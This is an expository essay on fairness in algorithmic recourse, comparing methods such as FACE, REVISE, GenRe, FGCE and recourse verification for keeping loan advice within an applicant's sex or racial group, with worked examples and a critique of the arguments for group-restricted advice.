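Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, leave sensitive attributes out of both the classifier and the recommended profile. They let the difficulty assigned to a change depend on the person's group, because the same change can take more effort in one group than in another. They also object that earlier methods for making recourse fairer assume access to everyone's sensitive attributes during training, which institutions rarely have. Many institutions may lack this information because they never collected it, and a lender in that position cannot adopt the within-group rule unless it first asks applicants for the information or estimates it from proxies.

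## How search methods keep groups apart

The simplest way to apply the within-group rule is to filter the records by sex before the search begins, as *ElliCE* does with stored cases. *ElliCE* also removes any record that might no longer be approved if the bank replaced its model with another equally accurate one. The closest remaining case therefore meets both conditions.

The system has to filter by protected attribute before it searches for the closest cases. If it fetched the two closest approved applicants and then discarded anyone of the other sex, the woman in the four-case example would get no advice, because her two closest cases are both men. The records also contain two approved women, and filtering first would find the nearer one.

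Men's records still have some influence on *ElliCE*'s advice to women, because the method uses the whole training set to estimate how much the predictions of equally good models could differ. It uses this estimate to determine which approvals would still hold if the model changed. A designer who tests the within-group rule by deleting the men's records should therefore leave both this estimate and the decision rule unchanged.

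### Filtering without revealing the profile

Filtering normally requires the applicant to show the bank her profile. The two-phase scheme by Meel and colleagues avoids this. The bank copies its accepted records to three servers that do not communicate with one another. The applicant sends each server a scrambled version of the values she wants to keep. By combining the three answers, she obtains one number for each accepted record yᵢ:

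ρᵢ · ‖h ∘ (yᵢ − x)‖²

x is her own record, and h is 1 for each feature she holds fixed and 0 for the others, so the squared distance covers only the fixed features. The servers multiply this distance by ρᵢ, a random nonzero number, so the result is zero only if the record matches her on every fixed feature. Otherwise, the multiplier hides the size of the difference. In the second phase, she learns the distances to the matching records and picks the closest. If no records match, the process stops and she knows that no accepted case meets her conditions.

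At this point she knows only the record's position in the database. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) adds a final step that delivers only this record. The scheme satisfies both rules, and no server learns her profile, the features she fixed or the case she chose.

The alternative scheme, which heavily penalizes mismatches, needs only one round. For 1,000 accepted records with 20 features each, it transmits 3,120 numbers instead of 9,180. But it reveals more about the bank's records, because a score can show how many fixed features differ. In a toy example with three records and three features, one of which was fixed, it revealed about three and a half times as much information as the two-phase scheme. Both schemes necessarily show the applicant which records match. If she fixes only her sex, she learns how many of the accepted applicants were women.

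### Freezing a feature while building a profile

When *ElliCE* constructs a new profile, it starts from the applicant's own and changes it in small steps. At each step it calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect the result. It sets the gradient to zero for immutable features:

new profile = old profile − η · (m ∘ g)

The gradient is g, the step size is η, and the mask m is 0 for immutable features and 1 for the rest. The applicant's sex therefore keeps its original value throughout the search, which enforces the fixed-attribute rule. On the German Credit data, an unconstrained search suggested changing an applicant's age. With immutable features frozen and a preference for few changes, the method instead recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period, which required a larger overall change.

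A mask works only if the search changes the features directly. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced REVISE, an early method that changes them indirectly. One neural network compresses a profile into a short list of numbers, z, and another turns such a list back into a profile. REVISE adjusts z until the decision rule accepts the resulting profile. This favours realistic combinations of features, but each number in z can affect many features, so a designer cannot hold sex fixed by freezing one number.

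An experiment with photographs shows how such a search can cross groups unintentionally. Joshi and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier on pictures in which all the black-haired people were male and all the blond people were female. They then used REVISE to alter faces until the classifier's prediction switched to the other hair colour. The apparent gender of the faces changed more often than with a classifier trained on a less skewed set of pictures. If most approved applicants in a bank's records are men, a search for approval could drift towards male profiles in the same way.

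To prevent this, REVISE can treat the immutable features as given. The model learns how the other features vary among people who share the same immutable features, and the search uses the applicant's own values for those features. The model generates only the changeable features, so the search cannot alter her sex. This satisfies the fixed-attribute rule but not the within-group rule, because a single network learns from the records of both sexes.

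Joshi and colleagues tried this on records of 11,984 pairs of newborn twins, holding the child's sex and month of birth fixed. They searched for changes that would switch the model's prediction from death within a year to survival. For one case, one version of the model recommended reducing the number of earlier births from eight to one, and another recommended acquiring diabetes. The researchers acknowledged that these recommendations were impractical. Holding sex fixed does not prevent impossible or harmful changes to features that are not also held fixed.

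### An infinite cost during training

GenRe, the method by Garg and colleagues, applies the constraint earlier, when it chooses the examples that train its model. It needs pairs of refused and accepted people, but ordinary records contain no such pairs. It therefore creates them by drawing accepted cases at random, with closer ones more likely. The probability of pairing a refused person x with accepted case i is:

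exp(−β · C(x, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−β · C(x, xⱼ))

C is the cost of the change, β sets how strongly closeness counts, and the sum covers all the accepted cases that the decision rule also approves with enough confidence. If two people differ in an immutable feature such as sex, C is infinite and the exponential is zero, so the method never pairs a woman with a man.

A finite penalty P for a mismatch in sex would fail if the records contained no accepted women, because every accepted case would carry the same penalty, which cancels out:

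exp(−β(dᵢ + P)) / Σⱼ exp(−β(dⱼ + P)) = exp(−βdᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−βdⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the cost without the penalty. If the cost is infinite, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which at least makes the problem visible.

Keeping the training pairs within groups does not guarantee that the trained model will satisfy either rule. GenRe generates a new profile one feature at a time, and its published procedure samples every feature, including sex and race. Sex and race never change within its training pairs, so the model should usually reproduce them, but it gives every possible value some probability. Copying the applicant's sex and race into the profile before sampling the rest would enforce the fixed-attribute rule. The within-group rule would require a separate model for each group, because a single model's recommendations for women also depend on the pairs of men in its training data.

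The constraint also depends on how the data record the groups. Garg and colleagues used versions of their datasets that reduce race to white and non-white. With that coding, a Black applicant and an Asian applicant have the same value, so even an infinite penalty does not keep them apart.

### Following a path through similar people

The methods above choose a destination without checking whether there is a plausible route to it. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argued that advice needs both. They give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salaries, which may be hard unless they first improve their skills. FACE looks for a chain of small steps, each leading to the profile of someone in the data:

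1. It makes each person in the data, including the applicant, a node in a graph.
2. It joins two people with an edge if their profiles are no more than a distance ε apart and the move between them is feasible. A *conditions function*, c, decides which moves are feasible.
3. It gives each edge a weight that increases with distance and decreases with the density of the data around it.
4. It selects as possible destinations the people whom the decision rule accepts with enough confidence and who lie in dense enough regions.
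5. It finds the path to one of them with the smallest total weight, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

In the version that estimates density directly, the weight of an edge in the experiments was:

wᵢⱼ = −log p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p̂ is the estimated density at the midpoint between the two people. Each unit of distance has a weight of 0.69 at a density of 0.5 and 3.00 at a density of 0.05. FACE therefore selects a route through the denser region even if it is four times as long as the direct route.

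Poyiadzi and colleagues propose storing a general graph from which the designer has removed the edges between people of different sexes. Each applicant can then remove more edges, such as those that involve getting divorced. The researchers' experiments used artificial points and images of handwritten digits, not records of people. On the artificial points, they began with strict settings and relaxed them until a path appeared. A lender could relax the distance limit in the same way, but would have to keep the condition on sex.

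With those edges removed, every case the applicant can reach shares her sex, however long the path, because each remaining edge joins two people of the same sex. If no path leads to an approved woman, she gets no advice, even if there are approved men close to her.

The same proof works for race, or for any combination of attributes that every edge must match. It fails if even one edge joins a woman and a man, because anyone who can reach the woman can then reach the man and everyone connected to him.

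### Why restricting the destination is not enough

A designer might instead leave the edges unchanged and require only that the destination be the same sex as the applicant. Suppose a refused woman has savings of 4, an approved woman has savings of 12, and a man has savings of 8. All other features are equal, the distance ignores sex, and ε, the largest distance an edge can span, is 4. The two women are 8 apart, so no edge joins them, but each is 4 from the man. The search can therefore go from the refused woman to the approved woman through the man.

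The destination satisfies the fixed-attribute rule, but the path to it depends on the man's record, so the advice breaks the within-group rule. Taken literally, the first step would also require her to become a man. A system could avoid this by reporting only the savings targets, 8 and then 12, but the man's record does not show that a woman with savings of 8 could take the second step.

Removing the cross-group edges excludes such stepping stones, but men can still affect the weights of the edges that remain. If the density estimate includes everyone, a step between two women has a lower weight when many men have profiles similar to theirs. This can change which path is shortest, and therefore which woman's record the advice comes from. To satisfy the within-group rule, the designer has to estimate density from women's records alone. Poyiadzi and colleagues also describe a version without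 a density estimate, in which the weight depends only on the distance between the two people, the number of features and ε. That version avoids the problem if men's records do not affect how the features are scaled.

Another version joins each person to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. As with filtering, the order of the steps matters. If the designer finds each woman's neighbours among everyone and then deletes the men, some women may have few edges or none. Choosing each woman's neighbours only from other women avoids this.

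### An error in the published algorithm

The pseudocode for FACE does not match the description in the text. According to line 2 of Algorithm 1, the program leaves out the edge between two people if

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) > ε and c(xᵢ, xⱼ) is True

and draws an edge in every other case. The text says that c determines whether a move is feasible, so True should mean that the move is allowed. The table compares the two versions.

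| Distance between the two people | Is the move allowed? | Edge under the text | Edge under line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ε | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Up to ε | No | No | Yes |
| More than ε | Yes | No | No |
| More than ε | No | No | Yes |

Line 2 adds an edge for every forbidden move. If c forbids moves between the sexes, the program joins every woman to every man, whatever the distance between them, so a female applicant can reach any man in one step. Reading True as "forbidden" does not solve the problem, because a woman and a man with similar profiles would still have an edge between them.

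The line would match the text if the program left out an edge when d(xᵢ, xⱼ) > ε *or* c(xᵢ, xⱼ) is False. The printed version is probably a slip, and it does not affect the proof, which assumes the rule in the text. But a programmer who copied the line would build a graph that does the opposite of what the designer intended. A simple test is to check that the finished graph has no edges between people of different sex.

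### Costs learned from past moves

An edge in FACE joins two different people, even if neither ever moved from one profile to the other. Data-Driven Action Recourse, the method by Madaan and Bedathur, instead learns from histories that follow the same people over time. Each history has 30 yearly rows in the loan data and five rows in the data on graduate school applicants.

The penalty for a move is proportional to −log p, where p is the move's predicted probability, so it grows slowly as moves become rarer. If half the people in the applicant's position make a move, −log p is 0.69. If one in a hundred do, it is 4.6, and if one in a million do, it is 13.8.

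The way the method generates advice can also weaken its soft penalty on a change of sex. The method starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a likely next profile. At each step, it also pushes the profile towards one the decision rule would accept. This push acts on the representation of the whole profile, including sex and race. If the bank's rule favours men, the push towards approval also pushes the profile towards being male, and only the learned probabilities counteract this.

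In a similar approach, Garg and colleagues trained a model of the same general type on accepted cases and steered it towards changes that take little effort, but the profiles it generated often broke the immutability constraints. It would be safer to reset the protected attributes to the applicant's own values at every step and check the decision again at the end.

Frequency is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a move may be rare because institutions used to prevent it. If few women in the histories became managers, the method will rate that move as difficult for women, even if employers would now promote them. Madaan and Bedathur wrote the rules that determine how people's circumstances change in their synthetic loan data. Their results therefore show that the method can recover such rules, but not that it can tell a difficult move from one that people were once denied.

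### Repairing the cases instead

A system can also use past cases to make the decision itself. A bank might find the five earlier applicants most similar to a new one and copy the majority decision. If the bank used to refuse women unfairly, this method repeats the unfairness. To counter this, the designer can change the recorded decisions, give some cases more weight, or learn a different similarity measure. These changes are meant to make decisions fairer, whereas hard separation restricts which past cases can serve as evidence for advice and leaves the decisions unchanged.

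Relabelling changes the recorded decisions, or *labels*. It marks some refused women as approved, usually those closest to approval, and sometimes marks some approved men as refused. This gives a within-group search more women to choose from, some of whom may be close to the applicant. But a relabelled woman never got the loan, so her record is useful as advice only if her profile would pass the bank's current decision rule. The system has to check that before recommending it.

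Weighting leaves the labels as they are. One common formula gives each case a weight that depends on the person's sex s and the decision y:

weight(s, y) = P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y)

Each P is a share of the records. Suppose a bank has records of 50 women and 50 men, and approved 20 of the women and 40 of the men. An approved woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, and an approved man gets 0.75. A refused woman gets 0.67 and a refused man gets 2. After weighting, the approval rate is 60% for both sexes.

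These weights matter when a decision is made by a vote among similar cases, but not in a search for the single closest approved case, because they don't change the distances. Weighting therefore affects recourse mainly by changing the decision rule, which may approve more women and require smaller changes from those still refused.

Learning the similarity measure does affect the search directly. The designer adjusts each feature's weight to keep decisions accurate while reducing the gap between groups, perhaps by giving less weight to a proxy for sex. But reweighting cannot replace a filter. In the four-case example, the first man is closer to the applicant than either approved woman in both income and savings, so no positive weights on those two features can rank a woman ahead of him.

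A filter also cannot fix the decision rule itself. If a bank sets a higher threshold for women, only changing the rule can lower it.

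## Small groups, larger changes and missing matches

Keeping groups apart leaves each applicant with fewer past cases to learn from. Splitting the case collection by one or more protected attributes divides it into *cells*. Two sexes, five racial categories and five age bands make 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 cells, so a bank with 1,000 approved cases has an average of 20 in each.

Small groups get far fewer cases than that. The Adult dataset, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces to a US population survey of March 1994, has five racial categories: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and Other. In the version that *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) used, 86% of the people are White. If the bank's 1,000 approved cases had the same mix, the ten cells for White people would average 86 cases each and the other forty would average 3.5.

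Favourable outcomes can be spread across groups even more unevenly than people are. According to *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024), fewer than 13% of the people recorded as Black, American Indian or Other in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000, compared with about 30% of those recorded as White or Asian. A search limited to high earners would therefore exclude a larger share of the groups that were already small.

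Some cells will be empty by chance. If a cell has a share p of all approved cases, the probability that a collection of n cases leaves it empty is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A cell that averages 3.5 cases is empty about 3% of the time, and one that averages a single case is empty 37% of the time.

### How distance grows as a group shrinks

Even when a cell has some cases, the nearest one tends to be further away. *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution* gives a simple argument for how much further. Scatter N points evenly through a space with a volume of 1 and D dimensions, one for each feature. Each point has an average volume of 1/N to itself, and a cube of that volume has sides of length N^(−1/D). The typical distance r to the nearest point is therefore roughly proportional to that length:

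r ≈ c · N^(−1/D)

Here c depends on the number of dimensions but not on the number of points. If a group has a fraction q of the cases, its nearest matches are further away by a factor of:

(qN)^(−1/D) / N^(−1/D) = q^(−1/D)

With four features and a group one-tenth as large as the whole collection, the factor is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. If one approved case in ten belongs to the applicant's group, the closest approved case in that group is on average about the tenth closest overall.

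The calculation assumes that the features are numerical, that the group's cases have the same distribution as everyone else's, and that they are spread fairly evenly around the applicant. It also assumes that she is among them, which is usually false for someone who was refused. Her distance to the nearest approved case is the gap between her and the region where the bank approves people, plus the spacing between records within that region. Only the spacing grows as the group shrinks. If the gap is 10 and the spacing is 2, multiplying the spacing by 1.8 raises the total from about 12 to 13.6, an increase of 13% rather than 80%. But if the bank has demanded more from her group, the group's approved cases will be further from her, and the increase can exceed 80%.

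The factor also depends heavily on the number of features.

| Features | How much further away the matches are in a group one-tenth as large |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 1.1 times |

With 20 features, everyone's matches are far away, so the low figure doesn't mean that a small group gets close matches. *Distance Distributions in Finite Uniformly Random Networks* (2008) shows that as the number of dimensions grows without limit, all the points become about equally far from the centre. Real features also overlap. Income and savings tend to rise together, so ten recorded features may behave more like four.

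### An audit of groups and their matches

*FGCE* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much women and men would have to change to reach a match when the search respects such constraints. Its method looks for a few favourable profiles that together can serve a whole group. Like FACE (Poyiadzi and colleagues), it uses a graph whose edges are small, feasible steps between people in the data. Edges have a direction, because a 30-year-old can become 35 but not the reverse. A person's candidates are the people with a favourable decision whom she can reach by following the edges.

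The graph splits into *connected components*, sets of people linked to one another by edges but not to anyone outside, so nobody can reach a candidate in another component. On the Adult dataset, the researchers fixed sex and race, allowed age and education only to rise, and left the other features free, including marital status. Because sex and race were fixed, every component contains people of only one sex and one race.

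Separating people by sex and race alone would produce ten components. The graph had 987 components for 16,192 women and 994 for 32,650 men, so most of the splitting came from the limit on step size and the rules on age and education. In the smaller German Credit data set, 310 women fell into 59 components and 690 men into 96, which left an average of only about five women or seven men in each, including refused applicants.

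The audit covered people who earned more than $50,000 but for whom a statistical model had predicted less. Fragkathoulas and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured cost as the straight-line distance between two profiles:

cost(x, x′) = √( Σₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² )

This formula treats several moderate changes as equal to one large one. Changing four features by half their range each gives a value of 1, the same as changing one feature by its whole range.

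For each sex, they then calculated the smallest number of profiles needed for full coverage, meaning that everyone in the group could reach at least one. They also calculated the cost for the worst-placed person when the profiles were chosen to minimize it. The women needed 5 profiles, with a maximum cost of 0.7, and the men needed 12, with a maximum of 1.2. In a 2025 revision of the paper, titled *FACEGroup*, the figures were 9 and 0.93 for women and 12 and 1.04 for men. The men do worse in both versions, but the gap in maximum cost shrinks from 0.5 to 0.11.

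The smaller group's lower costs may partly reflect its size, because both numbers tend to rise with the number of people in the audit. Each component with someone to serve needs its own profile, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody in an extreme position. In the 2024 version, the shares of women covered by a given number of profiles, or within a given cost, are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if the audit had only ten women. The men's shares vary in much smaller steps, which suggests a larger group. The women still did better on a comparison that depends less on extreme cases. Half of them had a profile within a cost of 0.25, and the corresponding figure for men was 0.38. With only one profile for each sex, however, 63% of the men could be served but only 40% of the women.

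The results also call for caution because the audit excluded anyone with no feasible candidate, so "full coverage" means coverage only of people who had a match. Suppose 60 of 100 women have no candidate and the other 40 each have one that requires a change of 0.5, while all 100 men have one that requires a change of 0.7. An audit of this kind would rate the women as better off. A fair comparison has to include both the share of each group without a match and the size of the change for those who have one.

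The 2025 revision also compared components within each sex, and those it identified as Black had the heaviest burden. It identified no component as White, although White people make up most of the dataset and must have their own components because no edge crosses racial lines. The result therefore ranks only the components the paper named and does not establish that Black people faced a heavier burden than White people.

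### Why two other methods lost coverage

Fragkathoulas and colleagues also tested two methods that produce advice for groups without enforcing these constraints. AReS generates if-then rules, and GLOBE-CE moves everyone in a common direction by different amounts. They placed the profiles each method recommended in their graph and counted the people who had a feasible path to one. They left out the Adult dataset because both methods covered very few people in it.

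| Dataset | Method | Coverage with no constraints | Coverage with all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student Performance | AReS | 68% | 60% |
| Student Performance | GLOBE-CE | 100% | 0% |
| COMPAS | AReS | 85% | 72% |
| COMPAS | GLOBE-CE | 100% | 0% |

Their own method covered 80% of the students and 90% of the people in COMPAS under all the constraints. It had an advantage because it chose its profiles from the same graph used for the test.

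Protected attributes account for an unknown part of these losses. In COMPAS, the constraints fixed sex, allowed age only to rise, restricted several features of a person's criminal record and limited the size of each step. They let race change, even though the same paper gives race as an example of an immutable feature. When the researchers lifted only the constraint on prior offences, AReS recovered from 72% to 80%. Lifting only the one on age made no difference. When they kept every constraint on the features but removed the limit on step size, AReS returned to 85%, so its loss depended on that limit. They did not test lifting only the constraint on sex, so GLOBE-CE's fall to zero cannot be attributed to holding sex fixed.

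### No match in the data and no possible recourse

If a search finds no match, the records contain no suitable case, but the applicant may still have a way to get approved. That depends on the decision rule and the actions open to her. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) call checking whether such a way exists *recourse verification*. A verification method returns yes if it finds an action that leads to approval, returns no if it proves that none exists, and otherwise abstains.

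They answer the question by listing the *reachable set*, which contains every profile that the person's possible actions could produce, and running the model on each one. For example, if an applicant could have any of five levels of savings, with or without a guarantor, her reachable set has ten profiles. She has recourse if the bank would accept at least one of them, even if no woman has ever had that profile. If it would refuse all ten, she has no recourse, however many similar women it has approved.

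A search through past cases can never prove that a person has no recourse. Kothari and colleagues list searching only among observed people as one cause of *blindspots*, where a person has recourse but the method finds none. They measured blindspots on HELOC credit records in DiCE, which constructs profiles instead of searching observed ones. With one model, DiCE found nothing for 42.7% of refused applicants, but about half of them (21.1% of all refused applicants) did have recourse. DiCE also gave 42.1% of refused applicants advice that broke the constraints, which made this error about twice as common as blindspots.

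The researchers proved that between 22% and 31% of refused applicants on HELOC, depending on the model, and between 7% and 29% on German Credit had no recourse. These proofs hold only for the actions that the researchers allowed. For German Credit, they did not allow changes to the amount or length of the loan, but on the same data *ElliCE* and the causal method by Karimi and colleagues recommended asking for a smaller loan. Some of the applicants counted as having no recourse might therefore have been approved for less money.

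Past cases can sometimes prove that an applicant could get approved, without querying the model. Suppose the data contain 1,000 people who repaid their loans and the model wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 50 people. If the applicant could reach the profiles of more than 50 of the 1,000, the model must approve at least one of those profiles. This test favours large groups. When sex and race are fixed, a woman can reach only profiles that share her sex and race, so if her group has only 20 repaid loans, she can never pass the test, even if she has several ways to get approved.

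Listing every reachable profile works only for features with a limited number of values. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw a random sample of reachable profiles instead, which also allows for continuous features such as income. If none of the sampled profiles gets approval, they can conclude that approvals are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than a share τ of the reachable profiles would succeed, the sample size n must satisfy:

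n > log(0.05) / log(1 − τ)

This means 29 profiles for τ = 10% and 299 for τ = 1%. The test cannot rule out a single successful profile among thousands, and that profile may be the one the applicant needs.

Cheon and colleagues also show how to find which constraint is blocking a person. They trained a model to predict rearrest from the records of 29,400 people in New York State. For 17.3% of those it predicted would be rearrested, hardly any permitted change would alter the prediction, not even clearing their criminal history. The researchers then lifted one constraint at a time. Lifting the constraints on age at release and on a record of drug abuse made the largest difference, which indicates that the model relied on those features more than on past offences. A bank could run the same test for an applicant who has no recourse. If she could be approved only when her sex or race is allowed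 to change, the decision rule is at fault, and adding more past cases will not help her.

### Filling an empty cell

The easiest remedy is to merge cells. Using two age bands instead of five reduces the 50 cells to 20 and raises the average from 20 cases per cell to 50. Age suits merging best because its values are ordered. A recommendation for a 41-year-old can draw on a 39-year-old's case, which a boundary at 40 would exclude. A window of a few years on either side of the applicant's age avoids fixed boundaries.

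Racial categories have no such order, so any merger is somewhat arbitrary. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* grouped Asian people with White people, while *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* used the categories white and non-white. An Asian applicant would get advice based on a different set of people under each scheme. Both schemes would formally satisfy a within-group rule, but only because the designer had redefined the group.

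A system that doesn't have to follow the within-group rule can also take financial features from another cell and test whether they would be approved with the applicant's own protected attributes, as in the four-case example. It then has to check whether she can reach that combined profile from her current one. Kothari and colleagues provide a routine that determines whether any permitted action leads from one profile to another. A profile that passes both tests is as good a plan as one from her own group, at least under the current decision rule.

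A designer who wants to keep the within-group rule can search the applicant's reachable set directly. This satisfies both rules because it uses no past cases. But it also gives up the evidence that someone has actually had the recommended combination of features. That loss seems acceptable when the alternative is a match too distant for the applicant to follow.

Collecting more data brings matches closer only slowly and does little for the gap between groups. Under the scaling rule with four features, halving the distance to the nearest match takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many cases. If every group grows at the same rate, a group one-tenth the size of another still has matches 1.8 times as far away. A cell also won't fill up if the bank keeps refusing the people in it because, as Kothari and colleagues point out, lenders learn about repayment only from people they approve.

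Sometimes the system has no advice to give, and the wording of that message matters. An applicant told "We found no similar successful applicant" can ask for a wider search or a human adviser. Telling her "Nothing you can change would alter this decision" may stop her from wasting a year on a hopeless plan, but the bank should say it only after verifying it. That finding is also a reason for the bank to examine its model. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues found two models that were about equally accurate, but one left 31.3% of the people it refused without recourse and the other 22.3%. On another credit dataset, the first type of model left 0.2% without recourse and the second 16.5%, so a bank has to check this on its own data.

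## Arguments for and against learning only from one's own group

Because the within-group rule can leave people with distant matches or none at all, it needs a good justification. The main one is an argument from attainability:

1. The same action can be harder, or less effective, for people in one group than for people in another.
2. Successful people from the applicant's own group show what someone like her can attain.
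3. Her advice should therefore come from them.

Yetukuri, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *Providing Fair Recourse over Plausible Groups*, ask how a refused applicant could join the approved people who share their socioeconomic background. In one example, a bank advises a single parent to increase their working hours from 32 to 40 a week. The parent may not have the flexibility to do that, and might be more likely to take a second job they can do from home. Yetukuri and colleagues argue that advice in line with what other single parents have done would be easier to act on.

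### Scoring advice against a group's successes

Their method divides the approved people in each group into clusters of similar profiles, using the same number of clusters for every group. It then scores a recommended profile x′ for someone in group g:

plaus(x′, g) = maxᵢ [ coverage(Sᵢ) × similarity(x′, Sᵢ) ]

Sᵢ is one of the group's clusters, and its coverage is the share of the group's approved people who belong to it. In the paper's worked example, similarity is 1 divided by the distance to the cluster, and the two clusters hold 25% and 75% of the approved people. A profile at a distance of 0.25 from the small cluster and 0.75 from the large one scores 1, while a profile with those distances reversed scores 3. The method therefore favours profiles close to a cluster that contains many of the group's approved people.

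The designer can then search for the easiest change that the decision rule accepts and that brings the person close enough to one of these clusters. The designer can set a different minimum closeness for each group. If the minimum is zero, the search returns the easiest change that the rule accepts, regardless of the clusters.

Yetukuri and colleagues also change how the bank trains its decision rule. Their procedure, Fair Feasible Training, minimises prediction errors subject to a limit on the gap between groups:

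|plaus_g − plaus_g′| ≤ ε for every pair of groups g and g′

Here plaus_g is the average score of the advice given to refused people in group g. During training, the procedure approximates it with the average distance between the group's refused and approved people.

They tested the procedure on the Adult dataset, with women and men as the groups. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression, each with and without the limit, and ran five existing search methods for 500 people with unfavourable predictions. Accuracy hardly changed, from 78.8% to 79.4% for the neural network and from 79.2% to 78.6% for the logistic regression. With ordinary training, the scores formed two separate peaks, and women's advice tended to end further from their own group's successes. The new training produced a single peak and advice with 31.7% fewer redundant changes on average.

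However, the recommended changes became larger in seven of the ten combinations of model and search method, by up to 22%. Recommendations from FACE still broke about 4.7 constraints each, so a better group score does not make advice feasible.

The experiment shows that training can narrow the gap in scores between women and men. Nobody tried to follow the advice, so it is unknown whether people find high-scoring advice easier to follow. The improvement came from changing the decision rule while the search methods stayed the same. A bank could use this training without restricting whose records inform the advice.

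### Less effective or more difficult

An action is less effective for women if the bank would approve a man who took it but refuse a woman who did the same. A system that can query the decision rule can test for this without discarding any men's records.

The within-group rule is easier to defend when the system cannot run this test, because advice that works only for other people can do harm. Suppose the woman in the four-case example copies the first man's figures, a change of 5, and the bank refuses her again because it requires more from women. She then needs a further change of 9 to match the first woman, for a total of 14. This is the same total as if she had aimed for the first woman's figures from the start, so she has wasted time and an application. Advice to take a course that only helps men would be worse, because she could not put that effort towards another plan.

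Difficulty is harder to test because it depends on the applicant's life as well as the bank's rule. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated an advantaged and a disadvantaged population. In one setting, the disadvantaged people put in more effort overall but still took nearly as long to get a favourable decision, because they started in worse circumstances. The simulation cannot show how large this effect is for real applicants.

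Sex and race are also rough guides to how hard a person will find it to follow a recommendation. Yetukuri and colleagues motivate their method with the examples of a single parent and a student with immigration restrictions, but their experiment grouped people by sex. A woman without children may find it easy to work longer hours, while a single father may find it impossible. Data on caring duties would distinguish these two people better than data on sex. An average for women may not describe a particular woman, and US courts have sometimes rejected decisions about individuals that relied on such averages. Yetukuri and colleagues acknowledge that an individual may be unable to act on the advice even if it has a high group score.

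The most direct way to learn what an applicant can do is to ask her. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* describes three ways to ask. People can sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The paper assumes that they will answer truthfully, since a false answer would probably get them advice that doesn't suit them. In its experiments, accounting for individual limits also revealed that the difficulty and realism of the advice differed between social groups. A system can therefore detect obstacles that are common in a group without assuming that every member faces them.

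An institution can also make the recommended action easier. In the experiments in *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), strong subsidies greatly reduced the gap between groups in how many people acted on recourse. Weaker subsidies could widen it, because they helped only people whose costs were already low, most of whom belonged to the advantaged group.

### What past success can show

Even another woman's record does not show that the applicant could reach the same profile, because the successful woman may have had savings from her family or a partner who looked after the children. A man with the applicant's income and caring duties may be better evidence of what she can attain.

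Past success also reflects the barriers people faced. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) used a simple model to study gaps between two groups. When neither group had an advantage, chance produced temporary gaps, but the groups were equal on average in the long run. When the group that was ahead gained a very small advantage through its social networks, the gap could become permanent. A lasting difference in success therefore need not reflect a large difference in ability, and a system that learns only from past successes cannot distinguish differences caused by ability from those caused by such advantages.

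When success is rare, the records are even harder to interpret. A bank may have approved only two women because only four applied, or because 400 applied and it refused nearly all of them. A search limited to approved cases finds the same two women either way. From those cases alone, we can't tell whether few women could reach the required profile, few tried, or the bank turned away women who had reached it.

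Scoring advice by how common it is can make this problem worse. Suppose a bank's 40 approved women form two clusters, 30 teachers and 10 engineers. At the same distance, becoming an engineer then scores a third as high as becoming a teacher. If employers used to keep women out of engineering, that exclusion lowers engineering's score, and the recommendations then steer women away from it.

A defender of the rule can reply that a barrier limits an applicant's options even if it is unjust. If employers still refuse to hire women as engineers, a woman who needs a loan this year gains nothing from being told how men qualified. This is a good reason to warn her about the barrier and show her what other women did. But old records do not show whether the barrier still exists, and hiding the men's route prevents her from judging for herself.

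The argument from attainability therefore supports giving extra weight to successful people from the applicant's own group, since a woman's success can show that a goal is attainable for women. It does not support excluding everyone else, because a man's success does not show that the goal is unattainable for women.

### When everyone follows the advice

Advice can also change how groups differ. *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation* (Gao and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes a system that tells men to improve their credit scores and women to get more education. If everyone follows this advice, the men and women who qualify will differ more than before. An economic downturn that made credit scores hard to raise would then mainly shut out men. The paper uses *segregation* to mean separation between people's features, such as income or education, not between where they live.

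Their model assumes that everyone can carry out the advice and does so, which they describe as the worst case for segregation. In a simple example, they placed people on a two-dimensional chart. Men and women tended to differ in horizontal position, while vertical position alone determined who would repay a loan. They measured segregation with this index:

SI = E[d(M⁺, F⁺)] + E[d(M⁺, F⁻)] − E[d(M⁺, M⁻)]

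M and F stand for men and women, the plus sign for people who would repay, and the minus sign for people who would default. Each term is the average distance between people from the two sets. The index rose from 2.90 to 3.23 when everyone who would default moved to the nearest profile the classifier would accept, and to 3.42 when they moved to the nearest realistic one.

This rise can occur without men and women moving further apart. For example, suppose a man who would repay is at (0, 2), and a man and a woman who would default are at (0, −2) and (3, −2). The man who would repay is 4 away from the other man and 5 away from the woman. If the two defaulters move straight up to a height of 0, those distances fall to 2 and about 3.6, but the difference between them grows from 1 to about 1.6, which raises the index.

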